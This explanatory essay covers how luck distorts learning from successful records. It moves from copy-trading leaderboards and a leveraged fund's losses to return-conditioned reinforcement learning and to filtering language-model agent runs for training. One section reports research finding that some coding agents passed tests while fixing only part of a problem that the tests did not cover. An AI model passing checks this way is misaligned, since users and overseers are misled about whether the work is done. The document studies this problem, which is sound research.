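This seriously weakens the idea that copiers can protect themselves by monitoring traders' conduct, but it concerns only changes in conduct. A trader who always borrowed heavily would show no change before the collapse, and Peng classes such collapses as sudden. The results don't show whether copiers could have avoided these traders from the start by checking how much they usually borrowed.

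### Why copiers get different results from leaders

A copier who knows exactly what a leader trades still may not match the leader's returns. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes this problem in prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at 50 cents and another 100 at 52 cents, and the shares are really worth 51. If the leader buys the first 100, a copier who arrives a moment later has to pay 52 cents, which is more than the shares are worth. This gap may not appear if new sellers arrive quickly.

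The researchers also tried copying in October 2026. Over ten days, simulated copying gained about 44 dollars and real copying lost about 3. The 18 trades that closed in both the simulation and the real account lost about the same amount in each, so most of the gap came from trades that only the simulation included. We can therefore learn little from the test about how much money copiers lose by arriving late, but it does show that a simulated record can look much better than the trades a copier manages to make.

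Differences in borrowing can matter far more than differences in price. In July 2026 Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, lost 67 per cent after large bets on AI companies went wrong, while the version of its portfolio that people copied through Autopilot fell by only about 30 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* that more than 5,000 people were still copying the portfolio in August, with about $28 million invested. Users had withdrawn only $3 million to $5 million when the trouble began.

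Autopilot builds its portfolios from investors' public filings. It buys the shares that a fund discloses but doesn't borrow, bet on falling prices or trade derivatives. Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily. If a fund has $100 of its own and borrows another $100, it can hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 30 per cent to $140, the fund has $40 left after subtracting its debt, a loss of 60 per cent. Its lenders may make a margin call, a demand for more money or less debt. To restore the original ratio of debt to its own money, the fund must sell $60 of shares and repay debt with the proceeds. If the remaining shares then rise by 35 per cent, the fund has only $68 after subtracting its debt. Someone who put $100 into the same shares without borrowing would have $94.50.

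Margin calls forced the fund to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a 10 per cent discount, and the same stocks then rallied. The Autopilot portfolio that copied the fund rose 35 per cent from its low point, partly because its users still held shares that the fund had been forced to sell. Copying the fund's stocks without its debt protected them in this case. A copier who borrowed to try to match a fund's returns would not have that protection, and the list of holdings doesn't show how much debt the fund has or how much is safe.

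Debt also distorts the record that attracts copiers. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, the fund was still up 88.5 per cent after fees for the year to September despite its third-quarter loss, which implies that it had more than quintupled investors' money in the first half. Someone who joined at the end of June would have had about a third of their money left three months later, while a ranking by return for the year would still have shown the fund as a top performer. The Autopilot version has the same problem on a smaller scale. Stanciuc reports a gain of 53.4 per cent since its launch in March, but people who joined shortly before the July fall did much worse.

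The filings are also out of date by the time copiers see them. On 17 November, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* described the fund's holdings as of 30 September. They included a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian cloud computing company whose shares fell 58 per cent in October. The filing did not show whether the fund had kept the shares or sold them before the fall.

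Users had some reason to stay with the portfolio in August. They had avoided the fund's worst losses, and if they had sold after a 30 per cent fall, they would have missed the rebound. But the portfolio held only 14 stocks, nearly all dependent on spending on AI infrastructure, with about 30 per cent in a single company, so its results over a few months mostly reflect how that one industry did.

### Rules for platforms and their rankings

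IOSCO surveyed regulators about copy trading and found that most regulate it under their general rules on investment advice or portfolio management. Some respondents saw benefits, including lower costs than professional advice and a chance for beginners to learn. The risks they named include unsuitable investments, heavy trading costs and poorly qualified leaders whom copiers trust because a platform lists them. Regulators were also concerned that leaderboards may mislead investors about leaders' expertise, strategies and risk-adjusted returns.

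The report recommends five good practices for firms that offer copy trading:

1. Check whether the service requires a licence.
2. Monitor marketing by the firm and its leaders, including what they disclose about pay.
3. Set up procedures for selecting and removing leaders.
4. Regularly review leaders' conduct and copiers' results.
5. Assess conflicts of interest, especially those that arise from how leaders are paid.

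None of the five practices specifies how platforms should display records, although the Heidelberg experiment showed that a ranking can change behaviour even when it contains no useful information. A platform could count losses on open trades and show copiers' earnings alongside the leader's. The fourth practice would already require firms to look at copiers' results, so publishing them should take little extra work.

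Some platforms use an algorithm to rate each leader's risk and disable copying above a certain threshold, which may protect copiers from the most dangerous traders. But if a platform removes leaders after they fail and deletes their records, its ranking will suffer from survivorship bias and could become more misleading.

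## When a machine copies runs that got lucky

A copier on a trading platform sees a leader's return without knowing how much of it came from the market. A developer who trains a policy on recorded runs has a similar problem in any stochastic environment, because some of the runs ended well after bad decisions. The developer usually has an advantage over the copier, because the failed runs are recorded too.

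Russo proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a stochastic environment. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can’t Count on Luck* that policies trained to imitate high-return runs can learn to gamble and lose. A choice between three bets shows why both results are correct, even though they seem to contradict each other.

### Asking a policy for a high return

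A developer whose runs have scores doesn't have to discard any of them. Instead, the developer can label every trajectory with its return, the total reward it collected, and train a policy to predict each action from the situation and the return together. In use, an operator asks this return-conditioned policy for a high return, and it acts as the runs that earned that much acted. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 under the name "upside-down reinforcement learning", and it became popular with the Decision Transformer in 2021. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how the Decision Transformer works:

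1. For every step of every recorded run, the developer calculates the return still to come.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the sequence of returns to come, situations and actions, and learns to predict the next action.
3. The operator enters a desired return, and the model chooses an action.
4. After each reward, the software subtracts the reward from the desired return and asks for the next action.

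The Decision Transformer did well in early tests, averaging 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated robot movement, compared with 54.2 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a more traditional method that was then a leading one, and 47.7 for behavioural cloning. Later, a small, ordinary network given the same return labels did about as well on most of these tasks, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the transformer.

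Paster and colleagues point out, however, that the usual test tasks were deterministic or nearly so. If a sequence of actions earned 90 points once in such a task, it will earn about 90 points again. When chance plays a part, the runs that earned 90 points include some whose actions would average only 50 if repeated.

### Three bets

Paster and colleagues use an example in which an agent makes a single choice. Action A returns 5 or −15 with equal probability, B returns 1 or −6 with equal probability, and C always returns 1. The averages are −5, −2.5 and 1, so C is best. The recorded runs come from a policy that picked each action equally often. The table shows how a new policy performs if it copies different selections of these runs. The first, second and fourth rows follow their example, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to other selections.

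| Runs that the new policy copies | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| Runs that returned 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5.00 |
| Runs with a positive return | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.38 |
| Runs that returned 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Each run with probability (return + 15) / 20 | 26% | 32% | 42% | −1.69 |

A policy that copies the most successful runs always chooses A, the worst option, because only A ever returns 5. A target return of 1 works much better, but the policy still picks B a third of the time, because half of B's runs also returned 1. No target return makes the policy choose C every time. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game and tried different target returns, its best average return was −0.02.

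The last row uses the labels for which Russo's guarantee holds. Here, they give a return of −15 a success probability of 0 and a return of 5 a probability of 1. An action's success rate is then its rescaled average return (0.5 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.8 for C), so raising the success rate also raises the average return. One round of copying raises the average return from −2.17 to −1.69.

Russo's theorem also applies to the second row, but there it guarantees an improvement nobody wants. If "success" means returning 5, the original policy succeeds in one run out of six, and the policy that always picks A succeeds in one out of two. Copying has tripled the success rate, as the theorem allows, while the average return has fallen by 2.83 points. The damage came from a cut-off that counts a return of 5 as a success and treats 1 and −15 as equal failures, not from filtering by itself.

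Repeating the procedure makes the difference larger. With the rescaled labels, which Brun and Sun's convergence result covers, the policy picks C 91 per cent of the time after ten rounds and averages 0.68. With the cut-off at 5, the policy never picks B or C after the first round, and more rounds cannot change that.

Keeping every run with a positive return works faster than the rescaled labels. After five rounds the policy picks C 94 per cent of the time. But this depends on where the cut-off falls. If C always returned 0 instead of 1, the same rule would discard every run of C and keep only the winning gambles. The average return would fall from −2.5 to −3.75 in one round.

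### Why more data does not help

Unlike most machine learning errors, this one can't be fixed with more data. Action A paid off in every run that returned 5, whether there are ten such runs or a million, so a larger dataset only makes the policy more certain of the wrong thing. No policy could make the gamble win every time in the real environment. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, for which they had 5 million recorded steps. The return-conditioned policy did no better with all of the data than with 5 per cent of it.

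*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for a similar mistake in a different family of methods, which infer what a demonstrator wants by watching it. In the test, a long path always reaches a goal worth 1 point, while a shortcut is equally likely to reach the goal or lose 100 points. Many of these methods assume that a demonstrator can follow any high-reward trajectory at will, even when the outcome depends on luck. A method that assumes this may conclude that the shortcut is better.

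Luck also affects which situations appear in the training data. Suppose chance sends half of all runs into an easy room, where 90 per cent succeed, and the other half into a hard room, where 10 per cent succeed. Nine tenths of the successful runs will then come from the easy room. Chance will still send a policy trained on those runs into the hard room half the time, but the policy will have had few examples of how to act there.

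This imbalance matters only when data is limited, because with unlimited data even a tenth of the examples is enough to learn what successful runs did in the hard room. Russo's bound on the harm from imperfect training grows with the square root of the ratio between how often the policy will meet a situation and how often that situation appears in its training data. Here the policy will meet the hard room five times as often as the successful runs did, so the bound is about 2.2 times as large as it would be without the imbalance. In plain text generation, the environment adds no luck between one token and the next, so this problem doesn't arise.

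### How high to set the bar

Developers often use a cut-off even when they have full scores, for example by training on the top tenth of runs. Russo worked out when this helps. In any situation,

gain with the cut-off / gain with faithful labels = influence ratio × alignment

The faithful labels are the rescaled ones above. The influence ratio measures how much more sharply the cut-off separates the actions than the faithful labels do. It is the spread of the actions' pass rates relative to their average, divided by the same figure for the faithful labels. Alignment is the correlation, across actions, between the pass rate and the true average return. The table applies the formula to the three bets.

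| What counts as a success | Influence ratio | Alignment | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.47 |
| A positive return | 1.84 | 0.91 | +0.79 |
| A return of exactly 1 | 4.26 | 0.995 | +2.00 |
| A return of 5 | 7.38 | −0.81 | −2.83 |

The faithful labels are safe but weak, because they make C only 1.6 times as likely as A to count as a success. Defining success as a return of exactly 1 separates the actions more than four times as sharply and ranks them in the right order. Defining it as a return of 5 separates them even more sharply, but ranks them in nearly the opposite order. High influence therefore makes a good criterion more effective and a bad one more harmful.

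Russo also gives a larger example with 100 slot machines whose payouts lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with most payouts close to 0 or 1. The remaining machine nearly always pays close to its average of 0.9. The original policy picks all 100 equally often, so it uses the good machine 1 per cent of the time.

With faithful labels, one round of copying raises that share to 1.8 per cent. If the developer keeps only payouts above 0.8, the share rises to about 3 per cent, because the good machine passes 92 per cent of the time and the erratic ones about 30 per cent. At a cut-off of 0.99, the good machine passes only 1.5 per cent of the time and the others about 7 per cent, so the good machine's share falls to about 0.2 per cent and the new policy is worse than the old one. The cut-off starts to do harm at about 0.97.

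Denrell and Liu found the same pattern among human performers, where very good results indicate skill but extreme ones indicate volatility. Unlike most human learners, a developer can check whether the cut-off was too high by measuring the average return of fresh runs by the new policy. The share of runs that pass the cut-off won't show this, because it goes up whether or not the cut-off was too high.

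### Labelling runs by what the agent controlled

A more ambitious remedy is to remove luck from the label. Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a policy trained in this way reliably achieves what its label specifies if and only if the label is independent of the environment's chance events. This means that, given what the agent did and what had happened up to that point, the label must not help predict what happened next. The label "This run chose A" passes this test, but "This run returned 5" fails because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

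Their method, ESPER, finds such labels in three phases:

1. One network reads each complete run and assigns it to a group. Training rewards groupings that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises groupings that help a rival network to predict how the environment will respond.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The developer trains a policy to predict the action from the situation and the group's average return, then asks it for a high average.

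In the gambling example, the ideal groups are the runs that chose A, the runs that chose B and the runs that chose C. Their averages are −5, −2.5 and 1. A policy asked for an average of 1 always chooses C, as ESPER did in the experiment.

In the first phase, the network has to group runs in a way that helps predict actions without revealing luck. It could avoid revealing luck by putting every run into one group, but that would teach the policy nothing. If it were trained only to predict actions, information about luck could leak into the groups. Paster and colleagues trained several versions on the gambling task and found that the versions whose groups leaked more information about luck performed worse.

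They also tested ESPER on two games. In their version of 2048, the player wins by making a tile worth 128, and the data came from a mixture of a random player and an expert. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of ignoring the rightmost column. Some of the recorded games came from a player who put every piece in that column, a strategy that wins only if the opponent fails to block it. The table gives the best average result for each method, where 1 is perfect.

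| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bets | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.2 in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The paper gives two different average scores for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.2 and 0.8. The first would mean winning about 60 per cent of games, and the second about 90 per cent. ESPER did better in either case, but the gap could be small or very large. The figures each come from only three training runs, on tasks that the researchers designed to expose the problem, so they are better evidence that the problem is real than that ESPER is the best general solution.

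ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. It also treats groups of runs with the same average return as interchangeable. For example, a car might pass an obstacle on the left in one group and on the right in another, with equal success. A policy given only the average return may mix the two routes, which could be worse than either.

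### Accepting what the agent cannot change

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) raised this last objection in *Dichotomy of Control* and proposed a method that avoids it. They start from a choice between a sure 10 points and a 1 per cent chance of 100. The gamble is worth only 1 point on average, but a policy asked for 100 will take it. That would be the right choice if the policy could also choose to win. They argue that a good policy should maximize over what it controls and average over what it doesn't.

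The method gives each run a code, a short list of numbers that summarises what the agent went on to do. Training penalises any information in the code about later rewards or situations beyond what the history and the chosen action already reveal. ESPER applied this condition only to situations, so random rewards could still affect how it grouped runs. A separate network learns the average return of the runs that share a code. When the policy is in use, the software samples many codes, picks the one with the highest estimated average and gives it to the policy as an input. Two behaviours with the same average return keep separate codes, so the policy doesn't blend them.

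Yang and colleagues proved that if the code contains no information about luck, and training is exact, the estimated average return equals the true average. They call this consistency. An ordinary return-conditioned policy that is asked for 100 points and averages 1 is severely inconsistent.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a frozen lake where it often slipped sideways. The researchers recorded 100 runs by a trained policy and made the data worse by replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones. With 30 per cent random actions, their method did about as well as the Decision Transformer. With 50 per cent, their method did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70 per cent, it still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer did little better than cloning all the runs. This makes sense, because the worse the recorded decisions are, the more of the good results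 must be due to luck.

Neither method can remove luck from a small sample. If only three recorded runs chose A, there is a one in eight chance that all three won, which would give A an average of 5 and make it look like the best choice. With ten runs, the chance that A's average beats C's is about 1 per cent. Picking the best of many codes also tends to favour those whose estimated returns are too high, an error known as the optimizer's curse. These errors shrink with more data, but those of a policy conditioned on a return of 5 do not. In the game 2048, ESPER came closer to its target returns when trained on more data.

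### When asking for a high return works

Ordinary return conditioning is simple and stable to train, so it is worth knowing when it is safe. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues answered this in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They proved that, with unlimited data, the gap between the return the operator asks for and the average return the policy earns is at most

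ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps in a run, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Each step departs from its normal outcome with probability at most ε, and at least a share α of the recorded runs earned the return the operator asks for. The operator must also reduce that target as rewards come in, as the Decision Transformer does.

For example, suppose a run has 10 steps, one step in a thousand goes differently than usual, and a tenth of the recorded runs earned the target. The policy's average return is then guaranteed to be within 1.2 points of the target, out of a possible 10. If only one run in a hundred earned the target, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing. Imitating rare successes is therefore risky even when luck is rare, because a large share of those successes may be lucky. If the environment is fully deterministic, some recorded runs earned the best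 achievable return, and the operator asks for that return, the policy is optimal.

Asking for slightly less sometimes solves the problem. If one action always gives a reward of 0.99 and another gives a reward of 1 only 1 per cent of the time, a policy asked for 1 always picks the second, while a policy asked for 0.99 always picks the first. But the operator has to know that 0.99 is the right request, and in other cases no request works. Suppose the better of two actions succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 10 per cent, but the recorded policy chose the better action in only 10 per cent of its runs. Each action then accounts for 9 successes in every 100 runs, so a policy that copies the successful runs picks the two actions equally often.

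In this last case, copying the recorded policy's successes raised the success rate from 18 per cent to 50 per cent, and a second round would raise it to 82 per cent. Both research groups use the case as evidence against return conditioning, because 50 per cent is far below the achievable 90. It is a good argument against expecting an optimal policy from one round, but it doesn't show that copying successes makes a policy worse.

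Imitation can go wrong even in a deterministic environment if the demonstrator was erratic. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a good branch, where the right action earns 1 point a step, and a mediocre one, where it earns half a point. The recorded policy takes the right action only 10 per cent of the time in the good branch but 50 per cent of the time in the mediocre one. Most runs with a total of, say, 3 points therefore came through the mediocre branch. The agent chooses the good branch only when asked for more than half the maximum total. If runs last 20 steps, fewer than one in 10 billion recorded runs would have earned that much.

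Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a simulation where an object had to reach a small goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. In the recorded runs, the object moved at random, and when it reached the goal, it had usually lost more points in the ring than it gained at the goal. The return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return.

In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues studied what happens when a policy repeatedly collects new runs and trains on them. They proved that the policy behaves almost optimally if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In environments with more randomness, they found cases where a tiny change in the odds makes performance change abruptly. Their analysis assumes a finite number of situations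 and exact training. They also note that Schmidhuber's 2019 paper acknowledged the problem with random environments and suggested using expected returns there, much as ESPER later did.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), addresses another weakness of return-conditioned policies, that they seldom do better than the best run in their data. Suppose one run earns 10 points in its first half and 2 in its second, another earns nothing and then 10, and both pass through the same midpoint. Neither run earned more than 12, so an operator who follows the usual rule can't set a target of 20. The new method instead sets the target at every step to the highest return that any recorded run earned from that point on. The target is 12 at the start, so the policy copies the first run, and 10 at the midpoint, so it switches to the second run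 and earns 20 in all. In a deterministic environment, this does at least as well as any target that follows the usual rule.

The same idea is dangerous when returns depend on luck. In the gambling example, the highest recorded return is 5, so a policy that is always given the highest recorded return as its target would choose A. To combine the best parts of different runs in a stochastic environment, a developer first needs some way to average over luck.

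### Estimating values instead of copying runs

Reinforcement learning has long had such a way. A value-based method such as Q-learning doesn't copy runs at all. It estimates how good each action is in each situation, using the rule

value of an action = average over outcomes of (reward + value of the best next action)

The average includes the bad outcomes, so a lucky win is weighted by how often it happens. In the gambling example, the estimates are −5, −2.5 and 1, and the method picks C. The rule works on single steps instead of whole runs, so it can also pass the value of a good ending back to a run that reached the midpoint and then went wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, calls this "trajectory stitching" and reports that value-based methods can outperform the Decision Transformer when a task requires it.

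<br>

Relying on the "best" action is also the rule's weak point, because the action with the highest estimate is probably overrated. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the method passes the error back to the previous step, where it takes another maximum. An agent that can try the overrated action will soon discover the mistake, but a method that has only recorded runs has no way to test it. The actions it overrates most are often ones that the recorded policy hardly ever took.

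Modern methods therefore use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data. One version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in the records. This ranks a good action with a long record above a spectacular one with a short record. However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods can be unstable to train. In their tests, these methods did best on most of the standard datasets, but a Decision Transformer did best on a task with a small set of good human demonstrations.

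Rawat compared the methods in a simulated shop that had 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items. Demand was random, and each method learned from 500 past seasons in which a sensible but imperfect rule had set the prices. The table gives each method's average profit as a share of the best possible.

| Method | Share of the best possible profit |
|---|---|
| Small return-conditioned network | 97.0% |
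| Behavioural cloning of all seasons | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| Three value-based methods with safeguards | 91.8% to 92.6% |
| Value-based method without safeguards | 24.7% |

The return-conditioned policies didn't learn reckless pricing here, even though demand was random. The past prices were already good, and luck in any one period was a small part of a season's profit, so a high-profit season probably wasn't a sign of risky prices. But conditioning on a high return hardly helped, since cloning every season did just as well. Relying on its own overestimates hurt the unprotected value-based method far more than copying lucky seasons hurt the others.

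## Do successful runs make good training examples for AI agents?

Chance affects most language-model agents much less than it affected the pricing software in Rawat's simulated shop. An agent that fixes software, for example, runs commands, and the same command on the same files nearly always gives the same output, so copying its successful runs should be fairly safe.

Luck affects which runs succeed. A language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The tests that define success may pass faulty work. A successful run can also contain serious mistakes that the agent later repairs, and filtering for success keeps the mistakes along with the repairs.

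The luck in an agent's own choices is easy to measure by having it repeat the same tasks. Slinko and colleagues trained a coding model on successful runs and had it attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified seven times. It solved 30.9 per cent of the tasks in an average attempt but 45.8 per cent at least once. It therefore succeeded in only about two thirds of its attempts at the tasks it ever solved.

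### Passing runs with poor conduct

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, examined how agents behaved in runs that passed their tests. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones. A program then scored each run's conduct in three steps:

1. It labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards.
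2. It merges other passing runs of the same task into a branching map. Steps that the runs share become one path, and different approaches become branches.
3. It compares the run with the map and awards up to 100 points.

The two largest parts of the score are worth 25 points each. One is for covering the steps on the closest path, and the other is for steady progress, with deductions for going back to an earlier stage or retrying blindly. Another 40 points depend on whether the run includes the same stages and steps as the map, in a similar order. The last 10 are for passing the tests.

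Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "lucky" if it scores below 47 and "ideal" if it scores 70 or more. By this measure, 122 of the passing runs (10.7 per cent) were lucky and 229 (20.2 per cent) were ideal. The proportion of lucky passes varied greatly between models:

| Model | Lucky share of passing runs | Pass rate (rank) | Average conduct score of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
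| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

Ranking the models by conduct instead of pass rate changes every model's position, and GPT-4o rises from last to third. The order by conduct was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it solved only the easier tasks, where tidy conduct is also easier. These models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

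The cut-off of 47 is somewhat arbitrary because Sahoo and colleagues took it from a different version of the score, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study. In a check on one task, scores also depended on which passing runs went into the map and sometimes on the order in which the program merged them.

### Would a lucky pass succeed again?

"Lucky" here means a low conduct score. It doesn't show that the agent would fail if it tried again, and the 122 lucky passes include several kinds of behaviour, some of which would probably repeat more often than others.

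In 42 of the runs, the agent kept making similar attempts until one worked. This wastes effort, but it can be very reliable. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the agent makes up to ten, it will succeed 97 per cent of the time. In another 41 runs, the agent fixed only part of the problem and the tests didn't cover the rest. Those runs might well pass again because the gap in the tests would still be there, so exposing this kind of luck would take stricter tests rather than repeating the runs.

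In 19 runs, the agent made a short fix and never checked it. These seem the most likely to fail on a second attempt. Five runs passed after long, unfocused exploration, and the other 15 used a valid approach that differed from the map. Calling those 15 lucky is a mistake that any judge who relies on agreement can make. Without them, the proportion of lucky passes falls to 9.4 per cent.

Repeated runs of the same task would show how much of this is luck in the agent's own choices. For each lucky pass and each ideal pass, a researcher could check how often the same model passed the same task in its other runs. The researcher should compare lucky and ideal passes on the same task, because ten tasks account for 63 per cent of the lucky passes. The collection averages about five runs per model and task, so there are nearly 500 other attempts to compare with the 122 lucky passes, enough to reveal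 a large difference in reliability.

Some evidence links conduct to results. A related version of the score ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one about 77 per cent of the time. This compares conduct with the result of the same run, but a developer choosing training examples needs to know about later runs. Sahoo and colleagues say that measuring the benefit for training would require fine-tuning one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another on the same number of randomly selected passing runs, then testing both on new tasks.

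### Too much credit for a single success

Many developers now train agents by reinforcement learning, which uses failed runs as well as successful ones. In a popular method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes every action in the better-than-average runs more likely and every action in the worse ones less likely. A mistake in a successful run therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the task. A refinement called GiGPO finds situations that occurred in several runs and compares what happened after each action taken there.

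Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, showed that these comparisons can reward luck. In their example, eight runs reach the same situation. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. GiGPO calculates

credit = (result of the run − average result) / standard deviation of the results

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. B gets a credit of +0.38. Each of A's successes also gets +0.38, but its one failure gets −2.65, so A's average credit is −0.05. The update therefore favours B over A on the evidence of a single run.

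The error can also go the other way. If B had failed, its credit would have been −1.73. In this example, an action whose true success rate is 60 per cent would lose credit on average, so the agent should learn to avoid it over many updates. Noise is the more serious problem, because a few lucky runs can push the agent towards a bad action before later runs push it back.

This noise becomes more common as agents improve, because a better agent rarely tries anything other than its preferred action. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and eight runs. The chance that one of the actions appears exactly once is 6 per cent if the agent chooses them equally often, and 38 per cent if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that the share of situations with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9 to 28 per cent during training.

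Their method, ECPO, gives less weight to actions that few runs have tried:

adjusted result = (n × average result of the action + κ × average result in the situation) / (n + κ)

n is the number of times the runs took the action, and κ is a constant that the researchers set to 2. This is the same shrinkage that applies to a fund's record, with a reliability of n/(n + κ). The reliability is one third for B's single success and seven ninths for A's seven results. The adjustment lowers B's result from 1 to 0.92 and hardly changes A's, which becomes 0.86.

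B still comes out ahead, because shrinkage towards a shared average can't move an action from above that average to below it. ECPO then divides the adjusted results by their own spread, which in a choice between only two actions undoes most of the shrinkage. A second correction matters more here. ECPO multiplies the credit by the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between actions, which is again a kind of reliability. In the example this share is only 2 per cent, so B's credit falls from 0.38 to about 0.03. (The experiments also used thresholds that may change the exact figure.)

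Li and colleagues tested ECPO on simulated household tasks and online shopping. With a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO succeeded on 92.7 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 87.5 per cent for GiGPO, and on 71.9 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 64.6 per cent. Its rewards also fluctuated less than GiGPO's late in training. On the household tasks, shrinkage alone reached 89.8 per cent and the second correction alone reached 89.6 per cent, so both seem to help.

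The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model: 1.1 and 2.3 points, no more than the typical variation between training runs. With the smaller model, success on one type of household task, moving two objects, fell by 10 points. GiGPO also improved without any correction, from 87.5 to 90.6 per cent, when the researchers collected more evidence by increasing the runs per task from eight to ten.

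### What filters do to the trained model

The most useful test of a filter is to train a model on what it keeps. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on its own attempts at software changes from real projects. A run counted as a success if a judge, also GLM-4.6, scored its final code at least 0.8 out of 1 for doing the same job as the human developers' code. Before this training, the model averaged 0.405 on five tests. Training on unfiltered runs lowered the average to 0.205, while training on only the successes raised it to 0.421.

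The filter therefore prevented a lot of harm but improved the model little. All of the net gain came from SciCode, a scientific programming test with 65 main problems, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169, or about seven more problems solved. On the other four tests, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly lower on average than the untrained one.

The fall to 0.205 is strange, because a model that learns perfectly from all its own runs should end up unchanged. Ordinary failures can't explain a drop from 0.608 to 0.090 on one coding test. The discarded runs may have contained something more damaging, such as broken output or endless repetition. If so, a much simpler filter might have prevented most of the harm.

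*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of filtering training examples for agents whose task was to improve small language models by finding data and training on it. The examples were runs by stronger models. The behaviour filter removed runs with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training method without examining any errors. The outcome filter removed runs whose final model was no better than the original. The table shows how an agent performed after training on the runs each filter kept. A score of 0 means no improvement over the original small models, and 100 means matching their developers' own improved versions.

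| Runs kept for training | Score | Cases improved | Cases with at least one completed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour only | 30.66 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Good outcome only | 26.13 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The agent scored 5.80 before training, so either filter alone left enough good examples for a large gain. The difference between the filters is too small to show which is better. With only 12 cases, a single case that rose from 0 to 54 would account for the whole difference. The outcome filter also improved one more case than the behaviour filter did. The behaviour filter also removed runs that failed to submit a final model in the right format, which is a bad outcome rather than a behaviour.

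Using both filters was much better than using either one alone. This result is harder to dismiss, and it held on three of the four types of test. About half of the gain over the behaviour filter came from the three cases that tested whether models could call software functions correctly.

Outcome filtering also affects which tasks the agent learns about. Gao and colleagues had many difficult mathematics tasks, but runs on them rarely produced a better model, so the filter discarded most of those runs. They blame the resulting lack of examples for their agent's weak results on a hard mathematics test.

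### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

A failed run may contain many good decisions. Slinko and colleagues checked 20 runs by hand and found that even in failed ones, at most 24 per cent of the steps were mistakes. To make use of the good steps, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each step. They then didn't train the agent to produce the steps labelled harmful, but left those steps in the text it read so that it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

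They tested this with 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by a stronger model. The results are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successful runs | 30.9% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs without harmful steps | 29.7% |
| All runs | 28.5% |
| All runs, without harmful steps in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All runs, without harmful steps in any | 29.4% |

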